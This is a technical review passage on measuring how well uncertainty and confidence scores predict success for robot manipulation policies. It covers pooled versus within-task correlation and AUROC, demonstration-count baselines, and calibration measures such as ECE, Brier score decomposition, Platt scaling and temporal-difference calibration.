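Researchers who have very few items per task sometimes pool them across tasks. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, tested whether success in simulation predicts success on a real robot for four methods that learn from videos of people. They considered a correlation over the four points within one task too unstable, so they calculated Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ over all 16 pairs of method and task. With the maximum number of human videos, r was 0.89 and ρ was 0.85. Four untied items can be in only 24 orders, so a perfect match within one task happens by chance once in 24 times. A two-sided test also counts the perfect reversal, so it could not reach p < 0.05.

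Sixteen points from four tasks are not independent, however, and part of their correlation can arise because some tasks are easier than others both in simulation and in reality. For one evaluator that Viola reanalyzed, scores that reflected only each task's average success rate would have given a correlation at least as high as the evaluator's pooled 0.93, even though such scores don't show which method is better at any task.

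Xiao and colleagues therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which compares methods only within a task. It comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). Each method's score is the largest difference in real success between it and any method that the simulation places in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV averages these scores over methods and then over tasks, and lower is better.

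Suppose four methods succeed in 80%, 60%, 55% and 20% of real runs. If the simulation swaps the two middle methods, each has a violation of 0.05, and the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.025. If it swaps the top two instead, the MMRV is 0.10. Spearman's ρ is 0.80 in both cases. The middle swap may not be an error, because a real difference of five points can easily be noise. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports the MMRV beside both correlations because Spearman's coefficient ignores how much better one policy is than another.

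In *H2RBench*, the MMRV was 0.06 overall, 0.17 for stacking bowls, and at most 0.04 for each of the other three tasks. Leaving out AMPLIFY, one of the four methods, lowered the overall MMRV to 0.007 and raised ρ from 0.85 to 0.90. Much of the disagreement between simulation and reality came from this one method, and a reader could not tell this from the pooled correlations alone.

The MMRV also limits the possible loss from choosing the highest-scoring method on each task. Viola proves that this loss is, on average, at most the MMRV times half the number of methods, provided that each task has a single top scorer. For an MMRV of 0.06 and four methods, the bound is 12 percentage points. Viola's general bound for a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.89 is 63 points. Both are worst cases, and typical losses would be much smaller.

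Researchers could use the same measure for uncertainty scores, with tasks in place of methods and a violation wherever the task with the higher uncertainty also has the higher success rate. Near ties would have little effect on it. In the earlier example of seven tasks that always fail, one lucky success in 150 runs left −ρ between 0.60 and 0.89, but it could raise the MMRV by no more than 0.005. To interpret an MMRV, researchers would still need to compare it with another score's MMRV on the same tasks, because its size depends on how much success rates vary. If every task had a success rate between 83% and 90%, even a completely reversed ranking would have an MMRV of at most 0.07.

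## Differences between tasks and differences within a task

A correlation with one point per task can't show whether a score predicts which attempts at a task will fail. A score can rank the tasks correctly and still be useless for predicting those failures, as 15 invented runs show.

| Task | Scores of successful runs | Scores of failed runs | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the plate | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 80% |
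| Close the drawer | 12, 13, 14 | 11, 15 | 13 | 60% |
| Stack the cups | 23 | 21, 22, 24, 25 | 23 | 20% |

Over the three tasks, −ρ is 1.00 and −r is 0.98. Within each task, however, the failure has the higher score in half of the failure-success pairs, so AUROC is 0.5. A supervisor could use the score to decide to watch the cup stacking rather than the bowl task, but not to choose among the five bowl attempts.

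If each task kept its five uncertainty scores but the failed runs had the lowest ones, the score would rank runs backwards within every task, and the within-task AUROC would be 0. Both correlations would stay the same because the task averages would not change.

### Illiteracy, medical treatment and grouped data

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed the same problem in data from the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946, but across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation was 0.118 across individuals and −0.619 across regions. Immigrants were more often illiterate than other people, but regions with many immigrants had less illiteracy. Robinson called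 correlations between group averages "ecological" and concluded that they cannot replace correlations between individuals.

In a robot study, tasks take the place of regions and runs take the place of people. Robinson's formula for the connection between the levels can be rearranged as

r = √(Bₓ · B_y) · r_between + √[(1 − Bₓ)(1 − B_y)] · r_within

Here Bₓ and B_y are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups. In the example, 97% of the variance in scores lies between tasks, but only 25% of the variance in outcomes does. The within-task correlation is zero, so over single runs −r is √(0.97 × 0.25) × 0.98 = 0.48. The same 15 runs therefore give a −r of 0.98 between tasks, 0.48 over single runs and 0 within tasks.

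Correlations between group averages also tend to be higher when the groups are larger. Robinson's correlation was 0.946 across nine regions but 0.773 across the 48 states. Similarly, averaging robot tasks into a few broad families could raise a score's correlation with success without making the score any better.

A year later, *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) described the related problem now known as Simpson's paradox. In an invented medical example, a treatment raises survival from 57% to 62% among men and from 40% to 44% among women. Overall, survival is 50% with or without the treatment, because most of the treated patients are women, who survive less often. The name now also covers cases in which combining the groups reverses the effect.

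Simpson had first used the same numbers for a pack of cards, some of which a baby had made dirty. In that example the combined table gives the sensible answer, and splitting the cards into dirty and clean is misleading. The right level depends on the question, so arithmetic alone can't settle it. For a robot, differences between tasks matter when choosing which tasks need more demonstrations, while differences within a task matter when deciding whether to start from the present position. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) makes the same argument for hospitals. If doctors use a risk model to choose whom to treat at one center, the relevant test is whether it distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients at the same center.

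### Pooled AUROC mostly compares different tasks

Switching from correlation to AUROC doesn't solve the problem if the runs of all tasks go into one pool. In the example, the pooled AUROC is 0.77, even though it is 0.5 within every task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, split the pooled value into two parts:

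AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_cross

Here w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs belong to the same task. In the example, that is 14 of 56 pairs, or 25%. If every task has the same number of runs, w equals (1 − B)/K, where K is the number of tasks and B is the share of outcome variance that lies between tasks, so with ten tasks w can't exceed 10%.

With thousands of tasks, w is close to zero. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied software agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In every dataset they examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. On one dataset of 80,036 runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of each combination of model and task had an AUROC of 0.945 when pooled, but 0.5 within those combinations. A predictor that used the first five turns of the current run had an AUROC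 of 0.69 when pooled and 0.54 within the combinations.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same gap in language models solving mathematics problems. A reconstruction of a published method for predicting success from the first four tokens scored 0.849 over pooled problems and 0.496 within problems. Bulut also points out that w is zero when each problem has only one attempt, so no pooled AUROC can then show that a method detects anything about the attempt itself.

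Pooling tasks can also reverse which of two uncertainty scores does better. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) examined 35 uncertainty methods on a language model's answers. In 66 comparisons, one method did better than the other within each of four tasks but worse when the tasks were mixed. Aligning the ranks of the scores across tasks removed all 66 reversals.

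### Scores based on distance from the demonstrations

Keller and colleagues tested uncertainty scores both between tasks and within tasks on the same robot runs. They trained SmolVLA with three random seeds and tested it on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, also called LIBERO-10, before and after ten rounds of further training. At each stage, each policy made three runs from each of 50 conditions per task, for a total of 1,500 runs. The success rate rose from 24% to about 50%. Every score used the same first observations, so differences between scores can't come from differences in the runs.

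For the kernel-variance heads, their own distance scores, they store the policy's internal representation of the first observation from each demonstration, about 1,500 in all, and rescale these representations so that no single direction dominates the distances. The score for a new observation z is

u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

The vector k(z) contains the similarity of z to each stored observation, and the matrix K contains the similarity between each pair of stored observations. The similarity of two observations at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant ℓ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, 0.001 or 0.01. The result is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of an unknown function.

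Suppose only one stored observation is near the new one, with a similarity of 0.5. With λ = 0.001, the score is 1 − 0.5²/1.001 = 0.75. Adding a second stored observation at the same distance on the opposite side would lower the score to 0.53. If the second observation were instead an exact copy of the first, the score would stay at 0.75, because the matrix K discounts observations that resemble each other.

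Keller and colleagues apply this formula at two places in the policy. KV-CTX uses the final output of the vision-language part, which combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. KV-DEC uses a late layer of the part that generates movements. Neither needs a second policy. KV-CTX scored 500 conditions in less than one minute of GPU time, compared with 39 minutes for velocity-field disagreement (VFD). Because neither KV-CTX nor KV-DEC uses the outcome of any run, both measure only how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

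### A count of demonstrations does as well

Keller and colleagues compared these scores with a trivial one, the coverage reference, which they call a reference for what the test rewards. It equals 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of training demonstrations of the task, so a task without demonstrations gets 1 and a task with 39 gets 0.025. The calculation does not use the images, the instruction or the policy.

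The table shows the task-level correlations averaged over the two stages, and the within-task AUROC for failure after ten rounds.

| Score | −ρ | −r | Within-task AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage reference | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.50 by construction |
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.63) |
| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66) |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 (0.51 to 0.60) |
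| Generative uncertainty (GU) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 (0.50 to 0.58) |
| Action entropy (ACE) | 0.43 | 0.44 | near or below chance |

Counting demonstrations matched or beat every learned score on both correlations. Before further training, the count reached a −ρ of 0.94 and a −r of 0.997, higher than any learned score. The averages imply that its correlations fell to about 0.70 and 0.66 after ten rounds, when KV-CTX had 0.69 and 0.70, so the count no longer had a clear advantage.

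The learned scores' correlations with success also seem to come largely from the number of demonstrations. Among the nine scores Keller and colleagues compared, those that followed this number more closely also followed success more closely. The Pearson correlation between the two was above 0.99 before further training and 0.94 after ten rounds. ACE is a good example because it isn't designed to detect missing knowledge. Before further training, its Spearman correlation with the coverage reference was 0.64, apparently because the policy's movements varied more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds, this correlation dropped to 0.21, and ACE's correlation with success also fell sharply.

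Keller and colleagues reply that recognizing coverage is still useful, because a robot in a new scene or on a new task has no demonstration count. The count also requires someone to label the tasks, while a learned score needs only the observation. This is a good reason to want such a score, but the LIBERO test doesn't show that the learned scores work where there is no count, because all ten tasks had one.

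The test is also unusually favorable to the demonstration count. Three tasks began with all their demonstrations and seven with none, so the count alone separated the tasks the policy could do from those it almost always failed. If every task had 40 demonstrations, the count would not vary and its correlation with success would be undefined. A learned score that still correlated with success would then be measuring something else, such as how much a scene differs from the demonstrations.

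### Why the within-task results are so low

The within-task AUROC counts a condition with one failure in three runs as one-third failure and two-thirds success. The best value was 0.61, which looks poor for a score with a task-level correlation of about 0.75. The scores also ranked the difficulty of conditions differently. After ten rounds, the rank correlation between KV-CTX and VFD was 0.59 over all conditions, but only about 0.26 within tasks.

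The outcomes partly explain this. Keller and colleagues split the variance in success into three parts, using the repeated runs to separate reproducible differences between conditions from luck.

| Source of variance | Before further training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between conditions of the same task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Between runs of the same condition (execution noise) | roughly 20% (the remainder) | 44% |

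Before further training, there was almost nothing within a task for a score to predict. After ten rounds, execution noise was the largest source of variance, at 44%. For a policy that succeeds half the time, that is as much noise as if 44% of the conditions were coin tosses and the rest always ended the same way. A pooled AUROC would also be a poor measure of how well a score predicts single attempts here, because few of the failure–success pairs would come from the same task. Applying the formula for w to this split gives about 3% before further training and about 7% after ten rounds.

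No score taken before the robot moves can predict execution noise, so even a perfect one would have an AUROC below 1. After ten rounds, about a third of the variance within tasks was reproducible. The share would be exactly one third in a task whose conditions had true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A score that ranked those conditions perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.83, so it is fairer to compare the observed 0.61 with 0.83 than with 1. The exact limit depends on how the success rates are distributed, and three runs per condition are too few to determine that.

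Noise therefore accounts for much of the shortfall but probably not all of it. If a third of the within-task variance is reproducible, the outcome of one earlier run from the same condition would predict the next with an AUROC of about ½ + ⅙, or 0.67. None of the scores met even this modest standard. Keller and colleagues' experiment with handing conditions to a stronger policy also supports this conclusion, since one observed outcome was a better guide than any score.

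Another possible reason is that the conditions look too much alike. LIBERO's standard starting positions differ little, and a small shift of the bowl might decide whether the gripper catches the rim while barely changing the policy's representation of the scene. In a separate experiment, Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the images, the instructions or the reported position of the arm, and the within-task AUROC was 0.76 for KV-CTX, 0.79 for KV-DEC and 0.75 for VFD. Those policies were also trained differently, on demonstrations of all ten tasks, so the improvement may not come only from the altered conditions. Still, the results show that these scores can separate failures from successes within a task when the differences are visible and large enough to matter.

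These results come from one policy architecture, SmolVLA, in one simulator with ten tasks and three seeds. The variance split is specific to this policy and benchmark, and it changed a great deal over ten rounds of training. On a real robot, worn grippers and changing light could add execution noise or create larger, more predictable differences between conditions. Other architectures may represent scenes differently, which could help or hurt distance-based scores.

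### Testing each level separately

Keller and colleagues recommend reporting a coverage reference, separating within-task results from overall ones, repeating runs to measure execution noise, and including variation within tasks that is known to matter. The coverage reference takes almost no extra work, since it needs only the list of training demonstrations. If earlier runs of the same tasks exist, each task's past failure rate is a stronger reference. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate this rate from the other runs, so that a run's own outcome can't affect its prediction. On a set of 6,727 agent runs, this reference alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding information from the complete current run raised the AUROC only to 0.923.

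To calculate a correlation within tasks, one can subtract each task's average from its scores and success rates before correlating them:

r_within = Σ(u − ū_task)(p − p̄_task) / √[Σ(u − ū_task)² · Σ(p − p̄_task)²]

Here u and p are the score and success rate of one condition, and the sums cover all conditions of all tasks. Medical researchers use the same calculation for repeated measurements of several patients. Bland and Altman (1995) warned in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* that simply combining such data could be highly misleading. Bakdash and Marusich (2017) give an invented example in *Repeated Measures Correlation* with ten people and five measurements each. The correlation is 0.96 within people but only 0.13 between their averages, so task averages can also hide a score that tracks success well within each task.

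With 50 conditions for each of ten tasks, the within-task correlation has 489 degrees of freedom, compared with eight for a correlation over the ten task averages. It is therefore much more precise for those ten tasks, but it is no better evidence about other tasks. It also assumes the same slope in every task. If a score rises with failure on half of the tasks and falls on the other half, the within-task correlation can be close to zero, so it helps to plot each task or report its correlation separately.

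Repeated runs matter more for within-task correlations than for task averages, because each success rate comes from a single condition. With the variance split measured after ten rounds, even a perfect uncertainty score could reach a within-task correlation of only about 0.58 with one run per condition, 0.78 with three and 0.91 with ten. These limits follow from the reliability formula for noisy success rates, applied to conditions instead of tasks.

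AUROC can also be calculated for each task and then averaged, as *SentryVLA* does separately for tasks seen and not seen in training. The average can depend heavily on how the tasks are weighted. For a model that predicted deaths after brain injury at 35 hospitals, van Klaveren and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates got more weight. The method they recommend, which allows the true AUROC to differ between hospitals, gave an average of 0.77 and a predicted range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital. Reporting a similar range for robot tasks would give users a better idea of what to expect on an unfamiliar task than the average alone.

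Keller and colleagues point to LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus for variation that is known to matter. These benchmarks test policies under changes such as moved objects, different cameras and reworded instructions. Such changes create new groups within each task, so a score can look predictive by separating those groups, just as it can by separating tasks. In Keller and colleagues' experiment, the policy never succeeded when its wrist camera was blacked out. A score could get a high within-task AUROC by detecting the blackout, without separating good starting positions from bad ones when the camera worked. Comparing runs with the same task and the same change would show whether the score can also separate starting positions.

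## From a ranking to a probability of success

A score can rank tasks perfectly and still be far off about the chance of success. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of its runs on five tasks, and reports a confidence of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%. Spearman's ρ and Pearson's r between confidence and success are both 1, so the robot is perfectly "calibrated" as Römer and colleagues use the word, to mean correlation. But it overstates its chances by 9 percentage points on the first task, 45 on the last and 27 on average. If it were allowed to start any task with a confidence above 90%, it would start all five, including one that it fails half the time.

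Now suppose the robot reports 70% for every task. If each task is run equally often, this is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all runs succeed, but it gives no reason to prefer one task to another.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, researchers group runs by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its success rate. Here are 20 invented runs in four groups.

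| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | −10 points |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 points |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40 points |

A reliability diagram plots the first column on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal. Here the 90% group lies above the diagonal because the robot was underconfident, and the other three lie below it.

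Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of runs. With nₖ runs in group k, N runs in total, a mean confidence of cₖ and a success rate of ȳₖ:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |cₖ − ȳₖ|

For the 20 runs, this is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.40)/4 = 0.20. The absolute values keep overconfidence in one group from canceling underconfidence in another.

### The Brier score and its three parts

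ECE is zero for the constant 70%, so it can't show whether confidence helps to tell runs apart. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ of each run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A success at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a failure at 80% adds 0.64. The sum over the 20 runs is 4.30, which gives a Brier score of 0.215 (lower is better).

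Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, prove that the score splits into a calibration term and a term for how uncertain the outcomes remain once the confidence is known. The second term can be split again, which gives the usual three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (cₖ − ȳₖ)²
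- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (ȳₖ − ȳ)²
- outcome variance = ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall success rate

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name, while higher resolution is better because it measures how much the groups' success rates differ. For the 20 runs, reliability is 0.055, resolution is 0.080 and uncertainty is 0.240, which gives a Brier score of 0.055 − 0.080 + 0.240 = 0.215. A constant prediction of 60%, the overall success rate, would score 0.240. The robot's confidence scores slightly better despite its calibration errors, and correcting those errors would lower its score to 0.160.

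In the opening example, the constant 70% confidence has a better (lower) Brier score than the perfectly correlated confidences, 0.210 versus 0.279, even though it doesn't rank the tasks at all. If the robot reported each task's true success rate, the Brier score would drop only to 0.190, because most of the uncertainty is about how individual runs turn out.

Brier scores of different policies are hard to compare because outcome variance depends on the success rate. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, always predicting a 60% chance of success would score 0.24, so a score of 0.10 is good. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, always predicting 95% would score about 0.05, so 0.10 is poor.

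### Bins, small samples and mixed tasks

Real confidence values rarely repeat exactly, so the groups are usually bins, such as all runs with a confidence between 80% and 90%. The choice of bins changes ECE. If the 20 runs above go into two bins, 60–70% and 80–90%, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.15 because the errors of −10 and +20 points in the upper bin partly cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that binning can underestimate calibration error in this way even with 15 bins, for some combinations of data and model.

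With more bins, each bin contains fewer runs, so its success rate tends to deviate more from the stated confidence by chance. ECE counts these deviations as errors, so it is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated score. The table shows the average ECE that chance alone would produce for such a score if its confidence were always close to 80%.

| Runs | ECE with one bin | ECE with ten equally filled bins |
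|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.057 | 0.205 |
| 150 | 0.026 | 0.080 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

With 30 runs and ten bins, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 is no evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated score can reach that value by chance. Researchers can estimate the chance level for their own data by drawing random outcomes from the stated probabilities and computing ECE again.

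Binned ECE can thus be too high or too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of runs usually have less bias than bins of equal width. Modern models tend to be highly confident, so with equal widths most runs land in the last few bins. No binning scheme removes the error completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without assumptions about the data, no method can be guaranteed to estimate the squared version of ECE accurately from a finite sample. The Brier score needs no bins, although its three parts do.

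Pooling tasks also hides errors on individual tasks. The constant 70% in the opening example has an ECE of zero over all runs, but it is 20 points too low for the easiest task and 20 points too high for the hardest. The average error per task is 12 points. Finer bins would not reveal this because every run has the same confidence, so the researcher has to draw a separate diagram for each task. That takes many runs, because even with 50 runs of a task and a success rate of 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is 6.5 points.

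### How well calibrated are action-token probabilities?

Zollo and Zemel tested whether the probabilities that a VLA assigns to its own action tokens can be used as its probability of success. They tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of those sets. They ran each of the 22 combinations 500 times, 50 for each of ten tasks. In the main test, they measured confidence before the first movement and calculated ECE with 12 equally filled bins.

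OpenVLA chooses seven tokens per step, one for each dimension of the movement, and the average of their probabilities serves as the confidence. If six tokens have a probability of 99% and the gripper token has 30%, the confidence is 89%. Training does not tie this number to the outcome of the run, so Zollo and Zemel treat it as a stand-in for the probability of success that needs testing.

The table shows ten of the 22 results. The last column, calculated for this report, is the Brier score from always predicting a probability equal to the success rate.

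| Policy and tasks | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| MolmoAct, LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
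| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE was lower on the sets of tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Their tokens encode movements in compressed form, which may make token probability a weaker predictor of success. UniVLA's ECE of 0.162 on the Spatial tasks must come mostly from underconfidence, because overconfidence can add at most 0.028 to the ECE of a policy that succeeds 97.2% of the time.

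The Brier score fell with the failure rate for all four models. Part of that drop is automatic, because when a policy succeeds more than half the time, fewer failures also mean less variance in outcomes, which lowers the score. Zollo and Zemel checked how much of the pattern remained when they gave every run the average confidence for its set of tasks. They conclude that the match between average confidence and success rate explains only part of the pattern.

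In all 22 cases, token confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction equal to the policy's success rate on those tasks. That constant relies on hindsight, but a success rate from earlier runs would do nearly as well. The published figures also imply a resolution below 0.01 in every case, and chance alone would produce about 0.003. Token confidence before the first movement therefore contained very little information about which runs would succeed.

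A score that is nearly constant can also have a low ECE. For UniVLA, using the highest probability among the chosen tokens instead of the average lowered ECE from 0.123 to 0.049. For each of the four models, the ECE with this method almost equals the failure rate, so the confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every run. Because UniVLA rarely fails, confidence near 100% looks well calibrated. For OpenVLA, which fails more often, the same method raised ECE from 0.170 to 0.251.

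### Calibration during a run

Zollo and Zemel also measured how calibration changes during a run, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then leveled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was also widest around the middle. The same happened with UniVLA.

A plausible explanation for the decline near the end is that the policy may still assign high confidence to its next arm movement after the bowl has fallen off the table, when the chance of success is close to zero. Averaging confidence over all steps so far steadily improved the Brier score but usually made ECE worse. The average separated failures from successes better but was still far too high for failed runs.

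The halfway point of a run is known only after the run ends. Failed LIBERO runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their midpoints come later. The curves show that the middle of a run can be informative, but a robot would need its own estimate of progress to use that.

### Averaging over instructions and rescaling each dimension

A prompt ensemble averages a policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", but the robot still acted on the original wording.

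| Policy and tasks | ECE, original instruction | ECE, prompt ensemble | Brier score, original | Brier score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

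ECE fell by about 40% for OpenVLA on two sets of tasks and hardly changed for the other models. On the Object tasks, it reached 0.036, about what a perfectly calibrated score would get by chance with 500 runs and 12 bins (unless the software corrects for this bias), so any further improvement would be hard to detect. The Brier scores improved much less. The ensemble also partly measures confidence in movements that the robot never makes, because a reworded instruction led OpenVLA to exactly the same first movement (ignoring the gripper) in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the tasks.

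Platt scaling is a more direct remedy. It uses runs with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that turns the stated confidence c into a corrected one:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

The constants α and β are set to the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Zollo and Zemel found that ECE can differ by a factor of two between dimensions of the movement, so a single curve fitted to the average may not suit every dimension. Their action-wise version fits one curve per dimension and averages the corrected values.

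The test used OpenVLA and MolmoAct, with 1,000 random splits of the 500 runs into 100 for fitting the curves and 400 for testing. Action-wise scaling, which does not change the robot's movements, consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases. But every split draws from the same ten tasks, so the result doesn't show that the curves would work on a new task.

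### Learning from the next prediction

A robot can update its predicted chance of success at every step, but it learns the outcome only at the end. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore define a sequential Brier score. The score at step t is the average of (f(hₜ) − Y)² over all runs, where f(hₜ) is the predicted chance of success given everything observed up to that step and Y is the final outcome.

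The best prediction after a given history is the true chance of success, p, because predicting f gives an expected squared error of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. In reinforcement learning, the value function is the expected future reward, which equals p if the only reward is 1 for success at the end. Methods for learning value functions can therefore also learn chances of success. A perfect value function is calibrated, but so are some other predictions, such as a constant equal to the overall success rate.

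The obvious way to train a predictor is to compare every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) training instead compares each step with the prediction at the next one, and only the last step with the outcome:

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² for all steps before the last, plus (f(h_T) − Y)² for the last step T

Suppose the predictions in a failed run are 60%, 70%, and then 20% when the bowl slips. Ordinary training pulls all three toward zero, even though the first two may have been reasonable. TD training pulls the 60% toward 70%, the 70% toward 20%, and only the 20% toward zero. Each prediction can thus draw on other runs that passed through similar situations, which makes training less sensitive to the luck of a single run.

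Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the method on four VLAs in simulation and on recorded runs of two real robots. Some predictors, like the failure detector SAFE, used the policy's internal features, and others used only its token probabilities. The table gives Brier scores on tasks left out of training, averaged over 21 random choices of those tasks. The constant is again calculated from the overall success rate.

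| Policy and tasks | Constant | Internal features, ordinary training | Internal features, TD | Token probabilities, ordinary training | Token probabilities, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
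| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

TD training had the lower Brier score in ten of the eleven comparisons. For most policies, it also beat always predicting the policy's overall success rate, which raw token confidence had failed to do in Zollo and Zemel's study. The exception was UniVLA, which succeeds 90.6% of the time. Predicting 90.6% every time would have given a lower Brier score than any of the trained predictors.

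Part of TD's advantage with internal features may come from tuning the ordinary version for AUROC and the TD version for the Brier score, which favors TD in this table. On two of the policies, TD made the probabilities more accurate but the ranking slightly worse. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, while AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65. For UniVLA, AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.64. For π0, both measures improved, with AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.83.

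The predictions can also guide the robot. In simulation, OpenVLA sampled ten possible actions at each step and took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, it succeeded in 55% of runs with TD training and 50% with ordinary training. This use depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't test their calibration.

### Asking an agent how confident it is

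When an agent controlled by a chat model states its confidence, the way it is asked affects calibration and discrimination differently. *Uncertainty in Action* measured calibration with ECE and discrimination with AUROC for three models playing Minecraft. The 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, with five attempts at each. The agents stated their confidence in what they saw and in what they planned to do, and the study averaged these numbers over the steps.

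| How the agent assesses its confidence | GPT-4V: ECE / AUROC | MineLLM: ECE / AUROC | STEVE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply states it | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Reviews its answer in a new session | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
| Reasons step by step | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| Makes a plan first | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
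| Lists several options with probabilities | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

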